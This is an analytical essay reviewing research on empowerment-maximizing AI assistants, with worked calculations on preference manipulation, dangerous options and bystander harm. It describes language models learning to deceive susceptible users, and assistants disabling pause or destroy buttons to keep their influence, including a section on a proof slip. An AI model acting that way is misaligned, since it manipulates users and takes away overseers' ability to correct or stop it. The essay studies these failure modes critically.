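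The simulation represented users' tastes as points on a circle. Tastes started near 130°, but users with tastes near 80° or 270° chose more predictably, so the recommender could get more engagement from users whose tastes moved there. An ordinary recommender trained by reinforcement learning moved users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one region.

The penalized version added up three scores for each item a user chose. The scores measured how well it suited the user's current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. Random recommendations took the place of the null policy. Average scores were as follows, with small differences in the totals due to rounding:

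| Recommender | Current tastes | Original tastes | Tastes under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

For the long-term recommender, the penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and left users with tastes much closer to those in the two comparison cases. The total is weak evidence that users were better off, because the penalized recommenders were trained on it. The measure also has Harms's problem with teaching. If good recommendations lead someone to love opera, the measure counts the opera they choose against the recommender, because it judges their choices by their original tastes.

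In these runs the recommender had access to the simulated users' real tastes. A company would have to infer tastes from clicks, so Carroll and colleagues also trained recommenders on a learned model of the users. The penalized recommender did almost as well, with a true total of 15.52. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the manipulative, unpenalized one's total at 7.17, about twice the true value of 3.36.

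### Choosing whose preferences count

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examined eight objectives for an AI whose user's preferences can change, assuming the AI knows exactly how those preferences would change. All eight either encouraged influence that the person might not want or were too cautious to be practical.

In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The AI can show them to him or do nothing. If it scores each moment by Bob's preferences at the time, it loses 100 points for the first exposure and gains 100 for each later one. The total becomes positive at the third exposure, so an AI that plans over at least three steps turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

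A stricter variant of Harms's factor requires Bob's preferences to develop exactly as they would have if the AI had done nothing. This rules out the conversion, but in most of the paper's examples it also rules out every option except doing nothing.

Another objective lets preferences change but scores the results by what the person would have wanted without the AI. This fails for Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. An AI that serves that ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet and hates it.

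The most cautious objective allows a policy only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would prefer that policy to the AI doing nothing. A Bob who has come to believe conspiracy theories always wants them, but the original Bob never does, so the AI has to leave him alone.

These toy cases prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. They do make it unlikely that a better baseline alone would repair Harms's factor, since the AI in these examples already had perfect information about people's preferences.

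### Removing the reward for influence

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the reward for changing someone's preferences without penalizing the change. They call a part of the world, such as people's political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately manipulating it. When the AI evaluates an action, it assumes that the delicate part will develop as it would under some default action, so it gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing that part.

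In the simplest example, a robot fetches an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts before the robot arrives. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the robot can push them into a river. An ordinary robot pushes them in. A robot with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the robot takes the short path.

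Under this method, the assistant in the faulty panel example would assume that the person will keep pressing the first button 90% of the time. Repairing the panel would still raise the score from 0.21 to 0.47, but making the person indifferent would leave it at 0.21. Teaching someone or blocking a propagandist when asked would not lower the assistant's score, and the assistant would have no reason to copy the influence of an imagined replacement.

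The method's weakness is that an AI with no reason to change people's preferences may still change them as a side effect of doing something else. The method is therefore safe only if careless influence does little harm, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet.

Their own recommender simulation didn't meet the condition. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their tastes. The path-specific objective slowed this drift with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Derek's unhappy career is a similar case, because the AI changes him by giving him what he wanted. Carroll and colleagues count that as an incentive to influence him, since every optimal policy influences him. Under Farquhar and colleagues' narrower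 definition, the influence is a side effect.

The calculation also depends on what the person's preferences would have been, which experiments can't establish for plans of more than one step. Developers would need a simulator or extra assumptions, and errors in either would affect the assistant's choices.

### Language models that target susceptible users

Language models can argue, flatter and lie, whereas the recommenders could only choose what to show people. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, such as a thumbs up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get better ratings. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

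The models were rewarded for approval, not empowerment, and the users weren't real, so this is indirect evidence about empowering assistants. But it shows that a language model can find a small group of users whose responses are worth changing. An assistant trained on effective empowerment would have a similar incentive to look for people whose habits are easy to unsettle.

The result also affects how developers should apply a similarity factor. Suppose an assistant moves 2% of a population from 50/50 to complete certainty and leaves everyone else undecided. The overall distribution moves only from 50/50 to 51/49, which gives a factor of about 0.9998, but the factor for each person the assistant manipulated is 0.5. A developer who checked only the overall distribution would miss almost all of the change.

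### Manipulation and legitimate persuasion

A sound argument and a skilful lie can both move someone from 50/50 to 90/10, and the similarity factor is 0.69 either way. The factor depends only on the starting and final distributions, but persuasion differs from manipulation mostly in how the change happens. Carroll and colleagues reach a related conclusion from Bob's case, where the same influence can seem desirable if the story changes and the mathematics stays the same. A formula that contains only actions, preferences and scores may therefore lack the information needed to tell good influence from bad.

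A reader suggested that a corrigible AI should do whatever its principal currently wants, including when it comes to influencing their future values. Harms replied with the example of someone who wishes on Monday that they would want to exercise on Tuesday, but doesn't trust an AI to rearrange their brain. An AI that serves their wishes might rearrange it anyway. Harms thinks a corrigible AI should wait for an instruction, even if the person's mistrust is unjustified. But this safeguard works only if the AI didn't manipulate the person into giving the instruction.

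Another reader thought the problem would get worse as AI systems became more capable. Suppose some sequence of images could rewrite a person's preferences. One AI might treat the new preferences as damage to its principal, while another might treat them as the principal's legitimate wishes. The two would behave identically until they were capable enough to find the images, so testing them before then wouldn't reveal the difference. An AI that is too quick to see manipulation may ignore real corrections, while one that is too slow can change its principal's preferences and then obey the new ones.

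Harms conceded that his formula requires the AI to form at least a rough understanding of human values to determine what not to disturb, though its developers don't have to supply that understanding in advance. Some of his readers had hoped corrigibility would avoid this requirement. He also said he knew of no better formula for the kind of change people object to.

His preferred approach is to train the AI on examples. Developers would choose a narrow set of familiar tasks, try to list every form manipulation could take in them, and train the AI to be passive everywhere else. They would then gradually relax the restrictions. The reader who had raised the propaganda problem warned that the examples could mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation, and that which one the AI learned would then be a matter of luck.

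## Incentives to hand over dangerous or irreversible options

An assistant that doesn't change a person's values can still do harm by giving them something dangerous. Channel capacity doesn't depend on whether outcomes are good or bad, and adding an option never lowers it, because the person could always ignore the option.

Suppose a person can reach any of four states, so their empowerment is 2 bits. If the assistant installs a switch that irreversibly destroys everything, the person can reach five states, and their empowerment rises to log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. A switch that added a harmless fifth state, such as one that made tea, would raise it by the same amount. Measuring what the person senses instead of the state of the world doesn't help, because sensing nothing counts as a fifth distinct reading.

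Jacob Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values and can simply empower people. One reader replied that a person might want to be unable to destroy the sun with a typo. The reader also imagined an AI that makes someone sit at a box that encrypts their actions and uses the result to decide the fate of the universe. The channel capacity between the person's actions and the outcome would be enormous, but they couldn't steer towards any universe they wanted.

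### How much risk the assistant accepts

The switch is less attractive to an assistant that plans ahead. Once the person has used it, none of their actions makes any difference, so their empowerment is zero from then on. Suppose the assistant adds up empowerment over time and multiplies it by 0.99 for each step of delay. Without the switch, the total is

2 + 0.99 × 2 + 0.99² × 2 + … = 2/(1 − 0.99) = 200 bits

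With the switch, let p be the chance that the person uses it in any one step. The total, V, is this step's 2.32 bits plus the discounted value of carrying on, which counts only if the person hasn't used the switch:

V = 2.32 + 0.99(1 − p)V, so V = 2.32/(1 − 0.99(1 − p))

At p = 0.1% the total is about 211 bits, and at p = 0.2% it is about 194. The assistant offers the switch when p is below the break-even point of about 0.16%. If p is just under that, the person has about a 50% chance of destroying everything within about 430 steps.

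This calculation does not depend on how terrible the result is. A switch that painlessly and permanently put the person to sleep would have the same limit as one that left them helpless and in agony forever, because both reduce later empowerment to zero.

A longer horizon lowers the risk the assistant accepts at each step. Raising the discount factor to 0.999 extends the horizon from roughly 100 steps to roughly 1,000 and lowers the limit to about 0.016% per step. Over those 1,000 steps, the assistant still accepts a total risk of about 15%.

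Goal-attainment power has the same weakness. The goals that Heitzig and Potham count cover every state, so a destroyed world counts as something a person might want. In their long-term formula for one reliable person, with ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the penalty at each moment is one divided by the number of reachable goals. The switch lowers that penalty from 1/4 to 1/5, while using it raises the penalty to 1 for good, assuming the world model treats the destroyed state as permanent. For someone who starts with n options, the limit on p is

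1 / (99(n² − 1))

where 99 is 0.99/(1 − 0.99). The two measures give these limits per step:

| Options before the switch | Channel capacity | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 0.067% |
| 16 | 0.022% | 0.0040% |
| 100 | 0.0022% | 0.0001% |

Goal-attainment power is the stricter measure in every row, but under both measures the assistant takes the greatest risks with people who have the fewest options. It could give a prisoner or a bedridden patient something it would refuse to give anyone else.

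Effective empowerment mostly avoids the problem because an option adds nothing until the person uses it. If the assistant looks one step ahead for information and adds up the results as above, the loss from using the switch outweighs the extra information at any realistic value of p.

Under the other two measures, whether the assistant installs the switch depends on its estimate of p. An assistant that assumes people are too sensible to use the switch will always install it.

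### Whether a long horizon rules out hazards

Cannell argues that empowerment matches what people want over a long enough horizon. Someone about to die has almost no empowerment, and over long periods the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals start with staying alive and gaining control. If so, an assistant that looked far enough ahead would protect people from hazards without any special rule.

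Critics of maximizing empowerment point to everyday restrictions such as fences at the top of stairs, laws that keep dangerous drugs off the shelves, and electrical sockets that hide live wires. Each limits what people can do, yet few would want an AI to remove them. Defenders reply that these restrictions are empowering overall, because a fall can kill or disable and addiction removes far more options than the drug adds.

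The critics answer that this defence assumes people make mistakes. A perfectly rational person wouldn't fall downstairs or take a drug that would ruin them, so for that person the fence and the drug laws only remove options. The assistant therefore needs a model of human error. Critics consider building one an ill-posed problem that contains most of the difficulty of alignment, which empowerment was meant to avoid.

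Some defenders say the assistant doesn't need such a model. They argue that a child may not understand what the fence is for, but the assistant does, and it should calculate the child's empowerment from its own knowledge of what a fall would do.

That reply is incomplete because, to justify the fence, the assistant must know what a fall does and also predict how often the child would fall. But it needs only a prediction, and accident records could supply one without anybody deciding which of the child's movements were mistakes and which were choices, so the critics overstate the difficulty for fences and sockets.

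Addiction is a better case for them. An addicted person can still physically do everything they could do before, so their channel capacity falls only if the addiction leads to something like poverty, illness or death. Suppose someone wants each of four things equally often, one of them a drug. After becoming addicted, they take the drug 90% of the time regardless of what they want, and otherwise choose correctly. The measures change as follows, in bits and with ζ = 2:

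| Measure | Before | Addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Channel capacity | 2 | 2 |
| Effective empowerment | 2 | 0.50 |
| Goal-attainment power | 2 | 0.04 |

Goal-attainment power drops the most, to log₂(1 + 3 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.04, because the person now reaches each of the other three goals only 10% of the time.

"Addiction is disempowering" is therefore true of measures that include how people behave, but channel capacity alone doesn't measure the loss of self-control. Cannell concedes that channel capacity also counts billions of dollars in cryptocurrency as already under anyone's control, because some sequence of keystrokes would give them access, even though nobody could work out the sequence. He concludes that a practical measure needs a realistic model of what an agent can compute. Such a model could also represent addiction, but it would be a model of human limitations, which the critics said the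 assistant would need.

### Building in human error

Heitzig and Potham accept that requirement. They suggest a simple model in which a person acts from habit some of the time and is otherwise Boltzmann-rational. The person's reliability can vary with the situation, which gives the assistant a reason to prefer situations where people choose well. This would presumably be a reason against offering a drug that clouds judgement. They propose the model mainly because it gives the assistant the right incentives, and it isn't a tested theory of how people decide.

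Accounting for human error, even crudely, can change whether the assistant installs the switch. Suppose nobody wants to destroy everything, but a person with five buttons, one of them the switch, presses the wrong one 10% of the time, with each wrong button equally likely. They would hit the switch by accident in 2.5% of steps. The limit for someone this unreliable is about 0.09%, so the assistant would not install it. It would install the switch only for a person who made mistakes less than about 0.27% of the time, or once in 370 choices.

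Setting ζ above 1 also reduces the credit for options that a person would often miss, but not for dangerous options that people can select reliably.

### Asking for confirmation

The assistant can also check whether an order was a mistake. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants the assistant to do either A or B and gives the wrong answer with probability ε each time. The assistant commits in advance to obeying only after k matching answers in a row (the first order and k − 1 confirmations). If any answer differs from the first, the person starts again.

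A round ends correctly if all k answers are right, which has probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. It ends with the wrong task if all k are wrong, with probability εᵏ. Otherwise the round repeats, with probability q = 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ. Each answer takes one step, so a round multiplies the value of success by γₕᵏ. The person's discounted chance of getting the task they want is then

C = γₕᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ + γₕᵏqC

which gives

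C = γₕᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γₕᵏq)

C is the same for both goals, so the assistant gives the person the most power by choosing the k that makes C largest. With 10% mistakes and γₕ = 0.99, the results are:

| Matching orders required | C | Chance of ending with the wrong task | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.891 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.958 | 0.14% | 4.1 |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.015% | 6.1 |

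Under this formula, the assistant scores best by asking once before it obeys. Asking again would prevent most of the remaining errors, but the delay would lower the score by more than preventing those errors would raise it. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would have no reason to ask at all, because mistakes don't affect its score.

A higher error rate doesn't always make the assistant ask more questions. At this discount rate, it obeys the first order if the error rate is below about 1%, but requires three matching orders if the rate is 20% or 30%. Close to 50%, it again obeys the first order, because the answers carry almost no information and further questions only waste time.

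The formula doesn't depend on what A and B are, because the formal result assumes that the assistant cares only about the person's power at the moment of choosing. If A is making tea and B is demolishing the house, the assistant still asks only once, and one person in 82 gets the wrong result. Heitzig and Potham argue informally that the assistant would delay irreversible actions, since obeying removes the person's chance to change their mind, but they don't calculate how much longer it would wait.

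The result also depends on errors being independent from one answer to the next. People who misunderstand a question may misunderstand it again, and people who see many prompts learn to click "yes". If people always repeat their mistakes, the confirmation prevents no errors and lowers C from 0.891 to 0.882.

Confirmation prompts can even make the assistant more willing to supply a dangerous option. In the earlier example, the person hits the destructive switch by accident in 2.5% of steps. If they also wrongly confirm 10% of the time, and prompts take no time, one prompt reduces the risk to 0.25% a step, which is still too high for the assistant to install the switch. Two prompts reduce it to 0.025%, below the limit of about 0.06% for this arrangement, so the assistant installs the switch, even though the person then has about a 22% chance of destroying everything within 1,000 steps.

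### Means of self-harm

Heitzig and Potham apply the same reasoning to anything a person could use to hurt themselves. They predict that the assistant would weigh the power the person gains from having it against the power the person might lose later. The assistant would hand over the means only if it believed the person would most probably not hurt themselves. It would be even less willing to supply the means to harm others. Heitzig and Potham present this as a hypothesis and don't analyse it formally.

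"Most probably not" still allows a large risk. Suppose a tool gives someone with four options a fifth, harmless one but also carries a risk of death. The assistant accepts a risk of up to about 0.067% per step, the same limit as for the switch. If a step is a day, that adds up to as much as 22% over a year. Raising the daily discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9999 cuts the yearly risk to about 0.24%, so the assistant's caution depends heavily on a number the designer has to choose. For a person with only two options, the daily limit is five times as high.

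The opposite worry is that the assistant would never let anyone die. A reader asked Cannell what an empowering AI would do if, after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems, the reader decided they had lived long enough. He answered that an AI that maximized only that person's empowerment would always prefer that they keep living, though one that maximized humanity's empowerment might tolerate some suicides.

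Cannell counts this in favour of empowerment. He imagines a happy man, Bob, who becomes suicidal because a cosmic ray caused a brain tumour. The earlier Bob would have wanted somebody to prevent this, and the later Bob would probably accept a cure. Another reader pointed out that several countries allow euthanasia.

Bob's case is persuasive because an illness produced his wish to die. The 500-year-old's wish has no such cause, but both deaths reduce empowerment by the same number of bits. To treat the two people differently, the assistant would have to know why each wanted to die, which is knowledge about a particular person's goals.

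### When the assistant underestimates mistakes

Every safeguard based on human error depends on the estimated error rate. Suppose the true rate is 10% but the assistant's model uses 1%. In the confirmation example, the assistant then obeys the first order. It expects C to be 0.980, but the actual value is 0.891, and the person gets the wrong task 10% of the time instead of 1.2%.

Overestimating the error rate lowers C much less than underestimating it. An assistant that believed the rate was 30% would require three matching orders, and C would be 0.958 instead of the maximum of 0.964. A designer who is unsure should therefore assume that people make more mistakes than they appear to, though not so many that the assistant stops asking.

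The consequences are worse with the destructive switch. If the assistant believes the person errs 0.2% of the time, it expects them to use the switch by accident in 0.05% of steps and installs it without any prompts. If the true error rate is 10%, the person has a 92% chance of destroying everything within 100 steps.

Watching the person may not correct the assistant's estimate of accidental use in time. To be 95% confident that the person would use the switch by accident on fewer than 0.067% of steps, the assistant would need to watch about 4,450 choices without an accident. During that time, the switch would have to be a harmless dummy, and the person would have to treat it exactly like the real one.

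Heitzig and Potham (2025) warned against wishful thinking in estimates of how often people act from habit, what those habits are, how rational people are otherwise and what they believe about each other. A model that makes people look more reliable also makes the assistant's score look higher, so any process that selects models for the power they predict would favour this error.

### Weighting options by value

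A more direct fix would give dangerous options less weight. Suppose the four ordinary goals each count as 1 and destroying everything counts as 0.01. The switch then adds only a hundredth as much as an ordinary goal. The penalty for a destroyed world, where no other goal is met, rises from 1 to 100 at every moment. Together these changes lower the acceptable risk by a factor of more than 10,000, from 0.067% a step to about 0.000006%. A weight of exactly zero would go too far, because the penalty would be infinite and the assistant would reject any action with the slightest chance of destroying the world.

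Setting such a weight doesn't require the assistant to guess what a particular person wants. Heitzig and Potham already expect the list of possible goals to come from statistics about people in general, and the same statistics would show that hardly anyone wants the world destroyed.

Even an assistant that doesn't guess anyone's actual goals must assume something about what people are likely to want in order to predict whether they will use a dangerous object. If it treated all five goals as equally likely, it would expect one person in five to want everything destroyed and would refuse to install the switch. It might refuse to supply a kitchen knife for the same reason. If it assumed that nobody wanted destruction, it would consider only the risk of accidents.

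Fixed weights work for extreme cases because almost everyone agrees about them. They work less well for motorcycles, strong painkillers or dangerous sports, which are worth the risk to some people and not to others. A single weight would be wrong for many people, and a personal one would require the assistant to infer the person's goals. Weights based on popularity would also give a harmless hobby that one person in a thousand enjoys no more weight than an equally rare wish to take poison. Distinguishing the two requires judging which options are good for people, not just measuring how many people want them.

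Cannell also suggests a mixture, using empowerment for long-term decisions and learned human values for short-term ones, where he expects values to be easier to model. But a dangerous option can involve both, since someone may want a drug for only an hour and live with the consequences for life. Penalties for irreversible changes would block the switch without assessing anyone's wishes, but they would also block irreversible choices that people have good reason to make.

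## Blocked commitments, dependence and losses to other people

Reaching one goal often rules out others, so an assistant that maximizes empowerment has a reason to stop people from finishing what they start. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Jacob Cannell argues that this conflict mostly disappears over long periods.

His argument is strongest when nobody knows what people will want later. Any model of a person's values contains errors, and values change, so the errors grow as the assistant plans further ahead. But plans for very different goals begin in much the same way, with staying alive, learning how the world works, and gaining wealth and allies. An assistant can help with these early steps without knowing the person's later goals.

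Cannell states this as a limit. Let V be the value a person places on a state of the world, P the power they have in it, and γ the discount factor. He claims that, for a wide class of values, the plan that maximizes the discounted sum of P becomes the one that maximizes the discounted sum of V as γ approaches 1. He refers to convergence theorems but doesn't derive the limit from them, and he accepts that it fails for someone who wants to die.

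He also argues that a selfish AI would need a good estimate of its own power, and that an altruistic one could apply the same estimate to people. If the estimate can't work, dangerous selfish AIs can't use it either. But a selfish AI can stop gathering power once it has enough for its own goal, while an assistant that values only someone else's power has no such stopping point.

Even when the limit holds, the person can end up with no benefit. Suppose savings grow by 5% a year and the value of spending them is proportional to the amount. Waiting a year multiplies that value by 1.05γ, where γ is the person's discount factor. At γ = 0.94 the result is 0.99, so the person should spend now. At γ = 0.97 it is 1.02, so waiting looks better every year. The patient saver and the assistant then agree at every step, and neither ever spends the money. Death normally ends the waiting, but Cannell expects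 AI to let people avoid it by moving their minds onto computers.

### Objections and replies

Charlie Steiner, a commenter on the post, objected that such an AI would want him to accumulate resources rather than spend them. Cannell agreed that it would favour saving. He suggested matching the AI's discount rate to the person's, but warned that the convergence breaks down if the rate is too high. He prefers his mixture of empowerment and learned human values.

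Another commenter gave the examples of tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree. Cannell replied that many such choices convert one kind of power into another. The submarine trip costs money but gives the tourist knowledge and a good story to tell. He accepted that someone who eats an expensive meal alone really does give up power for pleasure. The conversion argument depends on an exchange rate between money and good stories, and people with different goals would set different rates.

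The protesters are a harder case for Cannell because they give up power for something other than themselves. Another commenter pointed out that a person may simply want others to have power. Cannell conceded that maximizing one individual's empowerment could be a "tragic failure" and proposed empowering humanity, or agents in general. He left open how to combine people's power, and wondered whether treating everyone as a single coordinated agent might be enough. That probably wouldn't be enough, because the combined agent could be just as powerful if one person made nearly all the decisions.

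### Keeping people from finishing

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* concedes that empowerment may conflict with any goal, such as having a child, that limits a person's capacity to pursue other goals.

Suppose someone can bring about any of four outcomes at each step, which gives them 2 bits of empowerment, measured as channel capacity. A one-way door leads to a life in which they can bring about only two outcomes, or 1 bit. Until they go through it, an unlocked door adds a fifth possible outcome and raises their empowerment to 2.32 bits. With a discount factor of 0.99, an assistant that maximizes the discounted sum of empowerment leaves the door unlocked only if the chance that the person uses it is below about 0.33% per step, so it locks the door for people who want to leave.

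A longer horizon makes this worse. At a discount factor of 0.999, the limit falls to about 0.03%, because the assistant counts more of the options the person would give up. Cannell's argument depends on the conflict shrinking as the horizon grows, but here the conflict grows.

The commenters' main experimental evidence is the lunar-lander copilot that hovered when Du and colleagues set its empowerment bonus too high. Cannell attributes the hovering to the settings and says the game is too short to test his claim. He argues that a copilot that maximized empowerment would land if fuel were limited and there were years of work to do on the ground.

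His reply shows only that the copilot would land before the fuel ran out. If hovering preserves more options than standing on the ground, and leftover fuel has no later use, the best plan is to hover until the last safe moment, whatever the pilot wants. The settings don't support the argument either, because Du and colleagues used the pilot's goal to choose them.

An assistant that maximizes goal-attainment power can still keep the one-way door locked. With Heitzig and Potham's long-term formula and the settings used for the destructive switch, it unlocks the door only if the chance of use is below about 0.20% per step, a stricter limit than under channel capacity. Heitzig and Potham argue that their assistant would eventually obey, because a person whom it always blocks can't reach the goal, but their formal example, the one with confirmation prompts, ignores the future.

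In other situations the assistant would stall. Suppose four one-way doors lead to four rooms, each of which satisfies one goal, and the person can do nothing else while waiting. With ζ = 2 and both discount factors at 0.99, never opening a door gives a total penalty of 100, and opening one at the first request gives 99.2. Granting a random 1% of requests makes the person wait 100 steps on average, but it lowers the penalty to 75, close to the lowest total that any fixed percentage can achieve. The penalty is lower because the objective assigns more power to a person who is about to choose than to one who has already chosen.

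### Power that runs through the assistant

When a person's options depend on the assistant's help, the assistant can keep its score from falling by protecting itself. Heitzig and Potham study this with a pause button and a destroy button, which the assistant can enable or disable. The person has y bits of power from other activities while the assistant is active and only x bits while it is paused or destroyed. Each working button adds one bit, because it lets the person decide one more thing. The assistant expects the person to pause it with probability p at each step and to destroy it with probability q.

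Heitzig and Potham conclude that for most values the assistant disables the destroy button but leaves the pause button working, because a pause only interrupts its help to the person, while destruction ends that help permanently. The assistant also disables the pause button if it expects too many pauses or if its help, y − x, is worth too much. In their example, where y is 100 and x is 90, the pause button keeps working if p is below about 1 in 11.

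That figure depends on a slip in the proof. For one person with power I, their long-term formula gives each moment a penalty of 2^(−ξηI), but the proof uses I^(−ξη), which grows far more slowly as power falls. With the correct penalty and ξη = 1, an extra bit halves the penalty and the loss of y − x bits multiplies it by 2^(y−x). The assistant keeps the pause button only if

p < 1 / (γᵣ(2^(y−x) − 1))

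For the same example, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. The general pattern survives, but the assistant tolerates much less interruption. At γᵣ = 0.99, the limits per step are:

| Power added by the assistant's help | Pause button works if p is below | Destroy button works if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | any value | 0.17% |
| 2 bits | 34% | 0.07% |
| 5 bits | 3.3% | 0.008% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

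The last column assumes the assistant expects no pauses. All the limits assume full maximization. Under soft maximization, the assistant would sometimes leave a button working even when disabling it scores higher under its formula.

This result is a serious problem for corrigibility because people would use these buttons to correct the assistant. The higher the assistant's estimate of its own usefulness, the less it lets anyone interrupt it. An assistant with a faulty model might greatly overestimate how much it helps, and would then disable the pause button when people most needed it.

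The score also gives the assistant little reason to limit this dependence. As long as it expects to stay active, it gains by raising y, even if people lose skills and x falls. Heitzig and Potham add that the assistant might gain power faster than the people it serves. For example, it could share all its research findings, but people might not be able to understand some of them. They think it's debatable whether this is a problem if people's power rises too. But people who can't follow the research can't easily check what the assistant does with it, and they lose its benefits if the assistant stops.

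Cannell expects something similar on a larger scale. In his account, an altruistic AI would first build up its own abilities, because that is the most efficient way to empower people later. A selfish AI would do the same, so observers would have trouble telling them apart. He hopes the altruistic AI would eventually hand over its computing resources. He relies on tests in simulated worlds and inspection of the AI's internal workings to detect deception before then.

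### Planning for the assistant's own failure

To reduce dependence, Heitzig and Potham propose that the assistant's world model include a fixed chance, at each step, that the assistant stops working temporarily or permanently. They suggest a rate above 1 − γᵣ, which means above 1% per step when γᵣ = 0.99.

Suppose one plan gives people 10 bits of power while the assistant works but leaves them with 2 bits if it stops. Another plan teaches them to manage alone, so they have 8 bits with the assistant and 6 without it. An assistant that expects to work forever chooses the first plan. With ξη = 1 and permanent failures, it switches to the second once the assumed failure rate exceeds about 0.013% per step, far below the suggested 1%. Under the second plan, interrupting the assistant also takes away only 2 bits instead of 8, which raises the limit on pauses from 0.4% to 34% per step.

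The failure rate has to be held constant, because an assistant that could lower it would have a reason to make backups of itself or become harder to switch off, which would reduce people's ability to correct it. The proposal also depends on how accurately the model estimates how people would cope without the assistant.

A second version assumes that the assistant might become corrupted and start working to minimize people's power. This assumption could encourage the assistant to leave people with defences against it, a benefit the first version lacks. Heitzig and Potham sketch both versions in an appendix but don't analyse or test them.

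### Losses to bystanders

An assistant can also increase its user's power at other people's expense. Myers and colleagues warn that practitioners must decide whose empowerment to maximize, and that reversing the sign of their objective would produce a tool for weakening political opponents. Cannell notes that an AI serving a narrowly defined group of people might try to end human reproduction.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* tests whether such losses occur without anyone intending them. A user and a bystander each walk towards a goal in a 5×5 grid, and a new goal appears whenever they reach one. An assistant can move boxes that block their paths. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's effective empowerment over three steps and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind received a reward for the bystander's empowerment.

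After training, the researchers compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been beside an assistant that acted at random. They used 100 random layouts for each set of abilities. The bystander lost empowerment in these shares of layouts:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
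| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. The paper defines harm to include any loss, however small. If the researchers counted that way, an assistant with no real effect on the bystander would score near 50% from noise alone. Most of these rates are therefore hard to interpret, but the 96% is clear evidence of harm.

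That figure is for the goal-inferring assistant, which froze the bystander whenever they tried to move near the user. The empowerment-maximizing assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation assumed that the bystander would move at random. Its rate may be low partly because it was compared with a random assistant, which presumably froze people some of the time when it could.

Individual layouts are more informative about what empowerment maximization can do. In one, the assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left the box there because moving it didn't help the user. This counts as a loss compared with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box, but not compared with a null policy.

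The researchers also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the user's with equal weight. They tested this on 110 layouts. The ordinary empowerment-maximizing assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. These layouts can't be typical of the main experiment, where empowerment maximization disempowered the bystander at a rate of at most 56%. An assistant with the joint objective would need to know what actions each bystander can take, which is unrealistic in a crowded place.

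### Protecting a person's last choice

A plain sum of people's power lets a large gain for the user outweigh the bystander's loss of everything. Heitzig and Potham's aggregate limits such trades. Each person adds 2^(−ξI) to a total that the assistant tries to keep low, where I is that person's power in bits. Someone with no choice adds 1, while someone with a single choice between two options has 1 bit and adds 2^(−ξ). A person's contribution can't fall below zero however much power they gain, so their gain can offset only a limited loss to others.

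Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each. Taking the last choice from one of them leaves a total above 1, compared with (k + 1)2^(−ξ) before. No gain to the other k people can make up for this if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

At ξ = 1, the rule stops the assistant from taking a person's last choice to benefit one other person, but allows it if two others each rise from 1 bit to more than 2 bits. At ξ = 10, the rule protects that last choice even when taking it would benefit 1,023 others, and at ξ = 33, even when it would benefit about 8.6 billion, more than the world's population.

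The aggregate protects the last choice by giving the least powerful person priority in almost every decision, even when others lose far more than that person gains. Suppose one person has 1 bit of power and 8 billion others have 10 bits each, or 1,024 effective goals. At ξ = 33, the assistant would cut all 8 billion to just over 2 bits each, or about four goals, if this gave the one person an extra tenth of a bit.

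Heitzig and Potham concede that this aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights. But a right to keep one's last choice doesn't require such a strong aversion to inequality. A separate rule could forbid the assistant to take anyone's last choice and leave ξ low for everything else. The designer would then have to decide what the assistant should do when every available action takes someone's last choice.

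## Real control and perceived control

A choice is of little use to someone who doesn't know they have it, and people can feel in control of something that doesn't respond to them. An assistant meant to increase a person's control might therefore increase what they could do with full knowledge, what they would achieve given what they believe, or how much control they feel.

### Three panels with eight switches

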